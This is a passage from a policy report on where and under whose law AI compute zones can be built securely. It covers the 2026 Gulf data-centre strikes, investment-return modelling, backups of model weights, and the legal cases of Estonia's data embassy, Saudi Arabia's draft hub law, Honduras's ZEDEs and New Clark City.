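Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centres, physically separate from the other zones. The zones of a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, so data passes between them with very little delay (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). A customer with copies in two zones can keep working if a fire closes one of them.

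The March strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones at the same time, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

Local copies protect well against accidents because accidents are mostly independent. If each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03 per cent. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent yearly chance of a war in which each zone has a 50 per cent chance of being hit. Such a war would take out two or more zones half the time, which adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk, over thirty times the risk from accidents. A copy outside the attacker's range removes most of that added risk, but Amazon leaves it to customers to make one.

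A training cluster would be harder to replace than a bank's website. The bank needs a modest number of ordinary servers, which Amazon can supply in Europe the same day, but a developer that loses 50,000 AI chips needs another 50,000 in one place while chips are scarce. So although Amazon's customers mostly rerouted smoothly, their experience is poor evidence of how a training zone would fare.

### Data centres as military targets

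Iran said it struck the Bahrain site because the site had helped supply intelligence to the US military. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work. It suggests three motives: to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place for investment, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to disrupt daily life.

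Under the laws of war, an army may attack a data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians if the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. Cloud companies don't publish their customers or where each one's work runs, so an enemy can't easily tell a civilian site from a mixed one. A zone that barred military tenants and let outsiders verify this would have a better legal claim to protection. Scher and Thiergart wanted to exclude military work because it would make inspections easier, and this is a second reason to do so. But only one of the three motives for attack concerns military computing, so a famous American-backed campus would remain an attractive target for the other two.

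### How the return model works

Just Security's estimate of what the war costs a data centre comes from a model that two of its writers helped to build. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, compare a hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. For each country they estimate yearly revenue, then subtract equipment, construction, running costs and tax. They add up 12 years of these cash flows, plus a final value for the business equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Later money counts for less, at a rate of about 6 per cent a year after inflation:

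value = sum over 12 years of (cash flow in year *t* ÷ 1.06ᵗ) + (8 × average earnings ÷ 1.06¹²).

Revenue is calculated from a starting price of $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip, with the chips busy 70 per cent of the time. The price falls as newer chips appear, and the operator replaces its chips every four years. Each country's result is the average of two cases, one for a site that waits for the grid and one for a site that starts on its own gas generators. The result for an American site is roughly $10 billion.

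Of the costs and conditions a government can influence, delay matters most. Each extra year of delay costs the American site about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its value. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million.

The delay figure follows almost entirely from the discount rate. If every payment and receipt moves back a year, the total present value shrinks by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7 per cent, which is close to the published result. An investor who demanded a 10 per cent annual return because of the war would lose 9 per cent. The result is also less than half the cost of a year of idle capital on IFP's reasoning, which is about $1.25 billion for a site with $5 billion of equipment and buildings. It is lower because a late operator has often not paid for most of its chips yet.

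Revenue affects the site's value even more than delay does. A 5 per cent rise in revenue increases the value by about 8.5 per cent, yet the paper assumes the same revenue in every country. Before the war the UAE ranked first of the ten countries, 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States, but a discount of about 2 per cent to tenants would have eliminated that lead. In the paper's check of actual cloud prices, most countries fell within a band of 10 per cent, which is too wide to confirm so small an advantage.

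The UAE's lead depends largely on speed. One estimate is that the first chips are running 22 months after a project is announced or construction starts, compared with 24 months in the United States, but its authors have only moderate to low confidence in their figures outside the United States. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a separate cost comparison that leaves out grid delays, finds similar total costs in the two countries. It also notes that nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 MW or more in the UAE, so the 22-month estimate cannot be based on comparable finished sites there.

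### What the war does to the result

Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war out of their main ranking and added two scenarios. Just Security reports the milder one.

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital | None | 0.5% | 1% |
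| Value of a UAE site compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The UAE therefore loses about five percentage points in a short war. The paper doesn't divide this loss among the three causes, but a rough estimate is possible. For a site that costs $5 billion and is worth $10 billion, a six-month delay reduces that value by about $290 million. Computing equipment is about 80 per cent of the cost, so a 10 per cent rise in the rest adds $100 million. Insurance at $25 million a year comes to about $210 million over 12 years at the same discount rate. Delay is the largest of the three, at roughly half the total.

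The insurance assumption looks too low. The paper cites an estimate that the price of Gulf war insurance rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to 5 per cent of the amount covered. That is ten times the rate in the short-war scenario and five times the rate in the long one. Insuring a $5 billion site at this rate every year would cost $250 million annually, or about $2.1 billion in present value over 12 years, far more than the cost of any plausible delay. Nobody would pay exactly this, because prices in the first weeks of a war may not last and insurers were limiting how much they would cover. But the result is much more sensitive to insurance than the two scenarios suggest.

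A premium of 0.5 per cent also covers the insurer's losses only if war destroys fewer than one site in 200 each year. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) counts 233 data centres in the Gulf. Amazon reported three damaged on the first day, which is 1.3 per cent of that total. Damaged sites are not necessarily destroyed, and the total counts small sites the same as large ones, but this rate of damage is hard to reconcile with a 0.5 per cent premium while the war goes on.

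It is too early to measure the real delay. The Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled in May 2025, and 22 months from then is March 2027. If Stargate's first 200 MW misses its 2026 target by a few weeks, the target may just have been optimistic. An opening in late 2027 would fit the model's six-month delay much better.

### Prohibitive or overstated?

*How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who both worked on the model, says the war "destroyed the economic case for the original bargain". That is harsher than the model's results support, since a 1 per cent rise in revenue would cancel the 1.7 per cent disadvantage. The long-war result of 7.8 per cent is more serious, and after nine months without a settlement it is probably the more accurate of the two. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* points out that company directors have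 to justify a ten-year commitment to a place under threat from missiles. An average return doesn't capture this problem, because a board may refuse a small chance of losing everything even when the expected return is good.

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, published by the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) argues that the strikes did not change what attracts data centres to the Gulf. State funds can wait decades for a return, energy is cheap, and a signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. He adds that air defences coped well. Up to 6 May, 150 of 2,201 Iranian ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones got through, about 5 per cent overall.

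The point about distance applies only to inference, so a developer can train in a safer country and serve Indian users from the Gulf. The interception rate is also less reassuring for one valuable site than for a whole country. If each drone independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 14 at the same target has an even chance of at least one hit, and sending 45 raises that to 90 per cent. One drone can put a substation or cooling plant out of action, though it won't destroy a campus of 26 square kilometres.

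On 19 March, Semafor argued that investors had overreacted, citing the small number of damaged sites and the successful rerouting of major workloads. This was before Amazon lost the rest of its Bahrain region and before anyone knew that some data was permanently lost.

Investors have since divided largely by whether state or private money is at risk. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that state-backed Emirati companies kept building, and the Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund. EnterpriseAM cites figures showing 2.2 GW under construction in the Middle East, about twice the capacity already running. But Pure DC, a British developer with American backers, paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion. OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus,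 had still not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

Emirati firms are also investing abroad to spread their risk. The state investor MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris, and G42's cloud business is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 MW. Continued building at home therefore doesn't prove that the danger is small. Gulf governments supply much of the capital and want the industry for more than its financial return, so they accept losses that a private company would not. Soliman acknowledges that Gulf money reduces the risk for American cloud companies. A poorer host state could not copy this arrangement.

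### What a zone can buy for itself

Ordinary physical protection is cheap. Security consultants quoted by EnterpriseAM estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, and that advanced security costs up to 5 per cent of the construction budget. If construction accounts for $1 billion of a $5 billion site, advanced security would cost up to $50 million, about as much as a month's delay in the Carnegie model. However, these measures mainly stop people and vehicles.

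Protecting data centres from air attack makes them more expensive to build. Semafor reports that underground data centres cost over $2,000 per square foot in the United States. At that price, a buried hall of 500,000 square feet would cost more than $1 billion, still much less than the chips inside it. The UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant buildings for its campus, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. But transformers, cooling equipment and power lines are difficult to bury. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that hardening may not protect data centres from long attacks by cheap drones or from damage to the power supply.

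Soliman suggests dedicated air defences for large clusters, which would be easier than defending the whole country to the same standard. If a dedicated battery halved the share of drones that got through from 5 to 2.5 per cent, an attacker would need about 27 drones instead of 14 for an even chance of a hit. Iran had launched over 5,000 drones by May, so the battery would make an attack more expensive but wouldn't rule it out. The zone could pay for the battery, but the host country's armed forces would have to decide when to fire.

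Splitting the campus into several sites limits what one strike can destroy. Amazon's experience shows that this does not work if all the sites are within range and the attacker hits several. Each extra site also needs its own guards and inspectors, and a large training run is harder to organise across several sites.

A zone can't secure the sea lanes and ports it depends on. The war disrupted Jebel Ali and Fujairah, two ports that handle building materials for Emirati projects, and a zone's own customs office can't help if shipments don't arrive. A zone also can't easily replace staff who leave out of fear. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI workforce studied there, compared with nearly 70 per cent in the United States and over 90 per cent in Israel, and workers who moved to the UAE for a job can take one elsewhere. Brookings adds that a host state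 can't guarantee physical safety by signing an agreement.

### Copies abroad and weights kept inside

The Amazon customers who lost data had kept it in only one place. A zone that bans tenants from moving model weights out deliberately puts them all in the same position. Such a ban conflicts with the standard advice in an emergency. Soon after the first strikes, Amazon told customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

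The conflict is mild for a model trained elsewhere. If an American developer sends a copy of its weights to Abu Dhabi to serve customers, the original is still at home, so the operator can accept losing the Gulf copy. The conflict is more serious for a model trained in the zone, and most serious where the zone exists to limit training, because whoever holds the spare copy can continue training it where inspectors can't see.

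Under the upload limits described earlier, sending finished weights abroad takes weeks. A copy from which training can resume could take months, because it also includes running averages that guide each update and is usually several times larger. Guards could instead carry the copies out on encrypted drives. If they did this weekly, a strike would destroy at most about a week's progress. On 50,000 H100 chips, a week's training is worth roughly $11 million at IFP's prices, while the chips and their share of the building cost $2.25 billion. For a run of this size, the authority could therefore allow only infrequent copies under heavy guard without greatly increasing the tenant's potential loss.

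An encrypted remote copy of the weights is useful only if the key survives. A key kept only in the zone may be lost in the same fire as the weights, while a key kept with the remote copy lets whoever holds that copy use the model. Splitting the key, as in a consortium, would help. If any two of the tenant, the host state and the supplier state can unlock the copy, it remains usable if one party is lost, but two of them can also unlock it without the third.

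The zone must set its evacuation rules before an attack, because once the power is out and staff are leaving, monitors may not be working, and firefighters and salvage crews will enter without the usual checks. If the stored weights are encrypted, the zone can destroy the local keys and leave the drives behind. Moving the weights to the nearest working data centre without a plan would be much riskier.

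A restored model also needs a second site to run on, out of range of attack and with enough chips, guards and monitors. This site will usually be in another country. That country's government could search the building or seize the drives under its own law, whatever the tenant agreed with the first host.

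## Cases on whose law applies: data embassies, Honduras and New Clark City

A developer that restores its model at a second site abroad needs that country's government to promise not to search the building or seize the drives. Anyone who builds a compute zone in a foreign country needs similar promises for about 20 years. Governments readily make these promises before construction starts, when the investor can still go elsewhere, but they have less reason to keep them afterwards.

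### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, called this problem the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book about multinational companies. Mines are the clearest example. Before a company digs a mine, the host state offers low taxes because it is competing with other countries and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable. Once the mine is profitable, the company cannot move it. The host can then raise taxes or demand a share, and the company will keep operating as long as its income covers its running costs. Investors expect this, so they ask for higher returns at the start or stay away. A government that cannot bind itself therefore loses investment even if it intends to keep its promises.

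A government has less to gain from seizing an AI data centre than from seizing a mine, which would keep producing ore. Nvidia's chief executive puts the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at $50 billion or more, and computing equipment accounts for about four fifths of that. If the equipment loses its value evenly over four years, it is worth $20 billion after two. A government that seized the site then would get $10 billion of buildings and power equipment and $20 billion of ageing machines, and the United States could refuse to sell it replacements. The investor also regains some bargaining power each time the chips need replacing, because it can decline to buy new ones.

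A host is more likely to make smaller demands than to seize a site. It could raise the price of electricity or insist on a share of the chips for its ministries. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of a 100 MW American site, doubling the electricity price costs about 4 per cent of the site's value, and most operators would pay that rather than leave. In a zone for controlled training, the host could also weaken the controls, for example by excusing a favoured tenant from inspection, and paying the investor compensation would not restore them.

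Investors usually combine several safeguards.

| Safeguard | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The host owes the promise to another state, which can retaliate | States can withdraw, and many treaties exclude some subjects |
| Constitutional status | An ordinary majority cannot repeal the zone | A court or a larger majority can |
| Foreign law | The host's parliament cannot amend the law that governs the contract | The host's criminal, tax and land law normally still applies |
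| International arbitration | A panel outside the host's courts can order compensation | The money comes years later, and the site may stay closed |
| Supplier's leverage | The supplier state can withhold the next chips | The supplier state may not object, or may change its own terms |

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, is the main forum for arbitration between investors and states. Its member states must enforce the financial part of an award as if their own courts had ordered it, so a winning investor can pursue some of the losing state's assets abroad.

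### Territory, operator and chip

A host state's promise covers only what the host controls. The host can claim authority over a data centre because the building is on its territory. Another state can claim authority because the operator is one of its companies, and the state that supplies the chips can claim it because of the chips.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often these claims point to different governments. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded who operated each one. Chip counts were rarely public, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

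| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Same country as the site (excluding China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The paper combines these figures with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the rest, the US government has a possible legal claim over

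0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76,

or 76 per cent of world capacity. This calculation treats every project with an unknown operator as non-American. American firms account for about 75 per cent of the investment whose operator is known, and if the unknown projects had the same mix, the total would be nearly 89 per cent. Missing data on China pull the other way, since much Chinese capacity is unreported and unlikely to have an American operator. The paper also states that foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the investment. That figure includes Chinese companies in China, and without them it is about 49 per cent.

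The origin of the chips gives the United States an even wider claim. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs they could identify. A government that builds at home and hires a domestic operator has dealt with two of the three claims, but its supply of replacement chips still depends on American export rules.

A government may have a legal claim over a site without being able to control it. The United States can order an American company to hand over data stored abroad, and the host country can forbid the company's local staff to comply. The outcome depends on which government can hurt the company more, and on any agreement between the two. At Stargate UAE, the land is Emirati but the operators and chips are American, so the UAE could close the site but would struggle to run it alone. G42's own clusters have an Emirati operator on Emirati land,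 so US leverage there is limited to the chips and any private agreement between the two governments.

The data also bear on whether weak national conditions stop projects. Reports mentioned serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers, for 12 per cent of the projects. The most common reported causes were politics or regulation in the host country and shortages of money, energy, staff or chips. Russia had the highest rate, at 36 per cent, followed by Malaysia and Pakistan at 30 per cent, but Ireland had 27 per cent and the Netherlands 25, so the rates did not simply follow poverty or corruption. This doesn't show that poor or corrupt countries are equally good places to build, because, as the paper notes, companies may never plan a data centre in the worst of them. Data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

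### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia has tried to use a treaty to separate the law that governs its data from the territory where the data is stored. It keeps most public records only in digital form, and after large cyberattacks in 2007 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, its government wanted copies that an invader could not reach. Under an agreement that the two prime ministers signed in June 2017, Estonia keeps backups of essential registers, including those of land, population and businesses, in a data centre run by the Luxembourg state. Officials call this a data embassy.

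The preamble explains why the two states needed a new agreement. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects embassies and their archives, but its drafters had no rented server rooms in mind, and the two governments considered it an insufficient basis for hosting data. They therefore borrowed its main protections:

- The premises are inviolable. Luxembourg may not search or requisition them, and creditors may not have them seized to secure or pay a debt.
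- Luxembourg's officials may enter only with Estonia's approval.
- The protection covers the Estonian data and systems held there as well as the room.

Luxembourg's police could not lawfully take the drives in Estonia's data embassy, even with an order from a local court. A bank that rents servers in Luxembourg has no such protection because it is a private company, not a state. A developer that wanted the same protection for a backup of its model would need its own government to sign an agreement with the host country and take responsibility for what was stored.

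The design suits such a backup well because the second host would have promised another state not to seize the weights. The promise would not prevent a power cut or a missile strike, so the choice of host matters as much as the wording of the promise.

Data embassies are poorly suited to controlled training. Inviolability keeps out the host state's inspectors as well as its police, so the host cannot count the chips or check what they are being used for. The guest state would have to do all the supervising, including of its own companies. A treaty could make an exception for inspectors who read serial numbers and power meters but do not access the drives. Both states would have to agree on the details in advance, because a guest state with something to hide could otherwise dispute every visit.

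Estonia's good experience is also weak evidence about large sites. Luxembourg and Estonia both belong to the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg has no use for Estonian land records. Estonia had sunk little investment in the site and could move its few servers to another country within days, so Luxembourg never gained the leverage to renegotiate the bargain.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia has proposed offering similar protection on a commercial scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which foreign law would apply inside certain data centres in the country. The draft describes three types of hub.

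| Type | Who runs and uses it | Whose law applies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own exclusive use | The foreign state's, as far as the two governments agree | Agreement between the two states |
| Extended hub | A company, which can serve its own customers | The foreign state's | Agreement between the states, and another with the operator |
| Virtual hub | A service provider in Saudi Arabia, for foreign customers | That of a designated foreign state, for the customers' content | Saudi approval and designation |

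A private hub is essentially a large data embassy. An extended hub goes further by giving a company's customers a protection that normally belongs to states. In a virtual hub, courts in the designated country could issue orders about the customers' content, and Saudi courts would help enforce them.

The regulator consulted on the draft until 14 May 2025, and it is uncertain whether Saudi Arabia has enacted it since. The draft is therefore evidence of what the government was willing to offer, but it does not give tenants rights they can enforce.

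The virtual hub would probably be the easiest type to create and also the easiest to lose, because Saudi Arabia could designate a foreign state without negotiating a treaty and could later withdraw on its own whatever it had granted. The other two types rest on a promise to another government. Breaking that promise would damage diplomatic relations, and the damage would be serious if the other government were the United States and the kingdom were waiting for chips.

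An extended hub could also involve more governments than a tenant expects. If an American cloud company ran one under Indian law, Saudi Arabia would control the site and its electricity, India would regulate the data, and the United States would have a claim to jurisdiction through the operator and the chips. The draft covers whose law governs data, and none of its three hub types by itself limits what a tenant may train. The foreign state could apply its own limits, but companies might then ask for a hub under the law of a state that has none.

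### Honduras: zones with their own law

Honduras offered investors in its economic zones treaty protection, constitutional status, a separate legal system and arbitration, but the zones lost their legal basis within about a decade. Its Congress amended three articles of the constitution and passed a law in 2013 to create "zones for employment and economic development" (ZEDEs, by their Spanish initials). Foreign companies could administer territory with their own rules, courts and taxes, according to *Honduras* (2026) by Tercera Información, a Spanish left-wing outlet hostile to the zones. The American company Honduras Próspera Inc. founded the best-known zone, Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán.

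Honduras's Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the zones in October 2012. Two months later Congress dismissed four of the judges who had ruled against it, officially over a case about police reform, and then approved the constitutional changes for the new version. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the law authorizing them in 2022.

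In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared both the law and the constitutional amendments behind it unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous on this, but voted eight to seven to annul the zones from the beginning, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. Constitutional status therefore did not protect the zones, because the court could test the amendments against the rest of the constitution.

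The annulment also weakened the zone law's promise of a transition period. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that Próspera's chief executive, Erick Brimen, argues the law guaranteed a transition of at least ten years. If the law was never valid, a Honduran court has little reason to enforce that period. Brimen also relies on international agreements, including one with Kuwait. He says its 50-year guarantee extends to American investors through the trade agreement between the United States and Central America. An international tribunal can consider that argument regardless of the Honduran court's decision.

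### What arbitration has given Próspera

Próspera took Honduras to ICSID and at first demanded over $10.7 billion. It has since cut the claim to about $1.63 billion, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026). An arbitration specialist in the same article expects the award in 2028, six years after the repeal. An operator that had installed AI chips in 2022 would have replaced them, or given up, well before it knew whether it would be paid.

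Castro's government left ICSID in August 2024 to protect the country from claims of this size. Pending cases continued, and investors still filed new ones. In La Prensa's *PGR*, a lawyer for the state said that leaving had weakened Honduras's position because it had no part in choosing the arbitrators in some cases. Honduras rejoined on 16 August 2026 under President Nasry Asfura. Arbitration clauses are therefore harder to escape than constitutional guarantees, at least for claims that investors have already filed.

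But investors can lose before a tribunal considers the merits of their claims. In September 2026 a tribunal dismissed a $460 million claim by the Mexican company JLL Capital, which alleged that Honduras had expropriated its business. Infobae's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en arbitraje internacional* (2026) reports that the dispute concerned financial services, which the relevant chapter of the trade agreement did not cover. A treaty negotiated before cloud services existed may not make clear whether renting out chips is a protected investment, a telecommunications service or something else, so an operator should have that question answered before it builds.

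On 21 September the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint against two people linked to the zone, alleging treason and usurpation of public office, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Próspera says it is not a party to that case. A day later it proposed talks and promised to attract over $1 billion of investment if the government let it operate. The attorney general replied that he has to enforce the court's ruling but will listen to an offer. Neither side has announced a settlement.

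Businesses in the zones still operate, but without the legal regime that attracted them. Brimen counts about 600 companies and 3,500 jobs at the peak. A clinic or a software firm can carry on that way for a while, but a data centre with licensed chips would find it harder, because the supplier state would want to know which authority guarded the site and whose customer checks were valid.

### Consent as a safeguard

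Supporters of the zones can argue that Honduras broke its word, which is the state's fault and not a flaw in the design. They have a point about the ten-year transition, because investors relied on a published law and many had no part in how Congress passed it. If the tribunal orders full compensation, the guarantees will also have worked in the limited sense that investors were paid.

Yet the design assumed that the legal text would hold when voters opposed it, and it made opposition likely, because every later candidate could easily promise to abolish a zone that takes over courts and taxes. Asfura's party, which created the zones, has returned to power and brought Honduras back to ICSID, but it has not revived them.

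A site meant to last 20 years would span five presidential terms in Honduras. As a rough calculation, if each election carries a 20 per cent chance of a government that abolishes the zone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If the main parties accept the zone and the chance falls to 5 per cent per election, the chance over five terms is 23 per cent. Support from the opposition would therefore protect the zone more than a longer guarantee period would.

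Dubai's financial centre also has its own commercial law and courts, and it has lasted. Dubai's rulers don't face competitive elections and have so far wanted to keep it. A compute zone in the Gulf is less at risk from voters than one in Honduras, but more at risk if a small ruling group changes its mind. Honduras is also only one case, and its courts were part of the political fight, so it cannot show how often such guarantees fail elsewhere.

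### New Clark City: what the governments have signed

In April 2026 the United States announced a zone in the Philippines that seemed likely to raise the same objections. The State Department described it as a 4,000-acre (1,620-hectare) "Economic Security Zone" on the island of Luzon, the first of a planned network under Pax Silica, the American-led group that G42 hopes will adopt its monitoring. The site is in New Clark City, north of Manila, on former military land administered by the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a state agency.

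Press reports soon went further than the announcement. Beltran wrote in *Can a US-governed ‘Pax Silica’ hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?* that the zone would reportedly operate under American common law. Other reports said that American staff would have diplomatic immunity. According to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*, the head of the BCDA, Joshua Bingcang, answered, "That's their request but we did not agree to that."

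| Term | Where it comes from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of Pax Silica | Declaration signed in April | Signed, but not binding |
| Land free of rent for two years | BCDA's written offer of 9 April | Offered, with no signed framework |
| Joint governance, enforceable contracts, expert dispute resolution | State Department fact sheet | American description of the plan |
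| American law across the zone | Press reports | Rejected by Philippine officials |
| Diplomatic immunity | American request, according to the BCDA | Refused |
| Philippine law on leases and former bases | BCDA statement in May | Stated policy, not yet in a signed framework |

The declaration commits the Philippines to very little. It is two pages long and has no enforcement mechanism, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The BCDA's offer is more concrete but hard to interpret. Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica seen breaking ground in LEC by 2028* (2026) describes it as 4,000 acres for a "Coordination Office", which would plan infrastructure, mobilise investment and support training. That is far more land than an office needs, so the offer seems to combine a small government body with the industrial site around it.

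Part of the argument over American law may come from confusing different arrangements. Two companies in the zone could agree that New York law governs their contract and that arbitrators in Singapore settle disputes. Such clauses are ordinary in international business and leave Philippine criminal, tax and land law in force. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, US to build 1,619-hectare 'economic security zone' in Luzon* (2026) quotes the State Department's phrase "internationally enforceable contracts", which could refer only to clauses like these. American jurisdiction over the whole area would be a far larger concession, and immunity would put individuals beyond the reach of Philippine courts.

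The larger concessions would have been fragile even if the BCDA had granted them. In 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against a treaty that would have kept an American naval base in the country. If the BCDA had signed away jurisdiction over former base land, opponents would have had a strong argument for cancelling the rest of the deal. Bingcang instead calls the project a regular business contract that gives the United States no special treatment, according to Daily Tribune's *Investors’ Lease Act, BCDA Law to govern Pax Silica’s AI hub* (2026). This arrangement protects investors less, but it leaves a later government with fewer concessions to revoke.

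### How much of it is AI computing

The zone may contain no AI data centre. In the spring, American officials called it an "AI-native" hub, and The Next Web listed AI computing among its uses, alongside chip packaging and nickel, cobalt and copper processing. Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026) reports that by November the Philippine ambassador to Washington was saying no data centre would go there. Gulf News' *Apple, Nvidia, TSMC on Philippines wish list* (2026) puts AI data centres in Batangas, a province south of Manila. The BCDA now calls the site the Clark Advanced Manufacturing Park.

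The official forecasts fit the later description better. The project was forecast to bring about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years at a Senate hearing on 14 August, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. That is $350,000 of investment per job, which is plausible for factories but far below the roughly $50 million per job of a very large AI cluster.

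Senator Imee Marcos said the hub could need about 3 GW of electricity, roughly 16 per cent of Luzon's supply, and 65 to 90 million litres of water a day. Three gigawatts is three times the planned size of Stargate UAE, and AI data centres on that scale would cost at least $150 billion, more than twice the forecast investment. The power figure therefore either comes from an older plan or includes mineral processing, which can use a great deal of electricity. The BCDA says the site would generate its own power or contract for it separately. It also said in May that it would not allow heavy industry in New Clark City, which is hard to reconcile with the ambassador's emphasis on nickel.

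The published terms include no chip register, checks on tenants or limits on training, so New Clark City is a poor example of a zone for controlled computing. It is still a useful case because it shows how a democratic host has handled a powerful ally's requests about law.

### From the August hearing to the end of November

At the August hearing, officials told senators that foreign investors had not yet submitted a development plan and that consultations with affected communities were incomplete, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026). On 8 September the Senate met as a committee of the whole to examine the project. In early November the president's office said there was only a draft agreement, the Philippines was waiting for an American reply, and the two sides were still negotiating how to govern the zone (Daily Tribune,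 *Philippines awaits US response on Pax Silica deal, Palace says*, 2026). Donald Trump visited Manila later that month without signing the agreement.

Philippine trade officials still hope to sign by the end of the year and deny that any serious disagreement stands in the way. Bingcang, who led the negotiations for the BCDA, is moving to another agency. The ambassador expects Congress to pass a law establishing the hub after public hearings. A law would take longer than a contract, but it would make legislators share responsibility for the terms. In Honduras, only the party that created the zones took that responsibility.

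The people on the land have not agreed either. Members of the Aeta, an indigenous people, have sought recognition of their ancestral land there since 1994, and Human Rights Watch found no indication that the BCDA had obtained their free, prior and informed consent. On 24 November the BCDA promised senators that it would not displace anyone or clear farmland until it had secured funds and respected residents' rights, according to *BCDA commits to no Pax Silica evictions until funds, rights secured* (2026). The agency now counts 198 affected families, down from an earlier figure of close to 400. Future investors are supposed to pay for relocation, but Daily Tribune's *Eviction notices, but no funding?* (2026) found it unclear whether any had committed to this. Senator Bam Aquino, who was presenting the agency's budget, criticised the BCDA for describing the project first as data centres and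 then as a manufacturing hub, and said the local mayor had learned of the project from the news.

Residents who gain little from a zone have little reason to defend it when a new government reviews the terms. Balaoing-Pelkmans (2026), in *Pax Silica and the Philippine Industrial Upgrading Challenge*, warns that the hub could become an enclave that foreign companies design, own and run while Filipinos mainly supply the land and labour. Commitments on training and local suppliers would reduce that risk, and the Philippine government can secure them most easily now, while the United States still wants it to sign.

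Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has said that investments on this scale need to outlive administrations in both countries. The BCDA aims to break ground before the end of 2028. Philippine presidents serve a single six-year term, and Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s ends in June 2028. If the schedule holds, his successor will inherit an agreement and a site with almost nothing built on it, and could reopen the terms before investors have spent much there.

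## Cases under ordinary national law: the United States, Britain, Malaysia and China

Negotiators are still deciding who would govern New Clark City. The United States, Britain, Malaysia and China have avoided that question by keeping their ordinary law in force and giving favoured data centres land, tax breaks or an earlier grid connection. None of them designed its programme to control training, so these cases are better evidence on how to build a site than on how to secure one.

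| Question | US federal sites | UK AI Growth Zones | Johor, Malaysia | Guian, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What rule differs? | Leases on federal land, faster federal permits | Grid priority, cheaper power, planning help | Lower tax for listed industries | National policy steers computing west, with local incentives |
| What must operators do for security or monitoring? | No general duty since July 2025; leases may add terms | Nothing under the zone policy; a cyber test for "strategic" sites since October 2026 | Disclose US-controlled chips and power use, under a planned national law | Meet a renewable energy target; no special control on training reported |
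| Where does the power come from? | New gas plants and batteries on site | Mostly the public grid | The public grid, with 12.3 GW secured nationally | A region with much wind and solar power |
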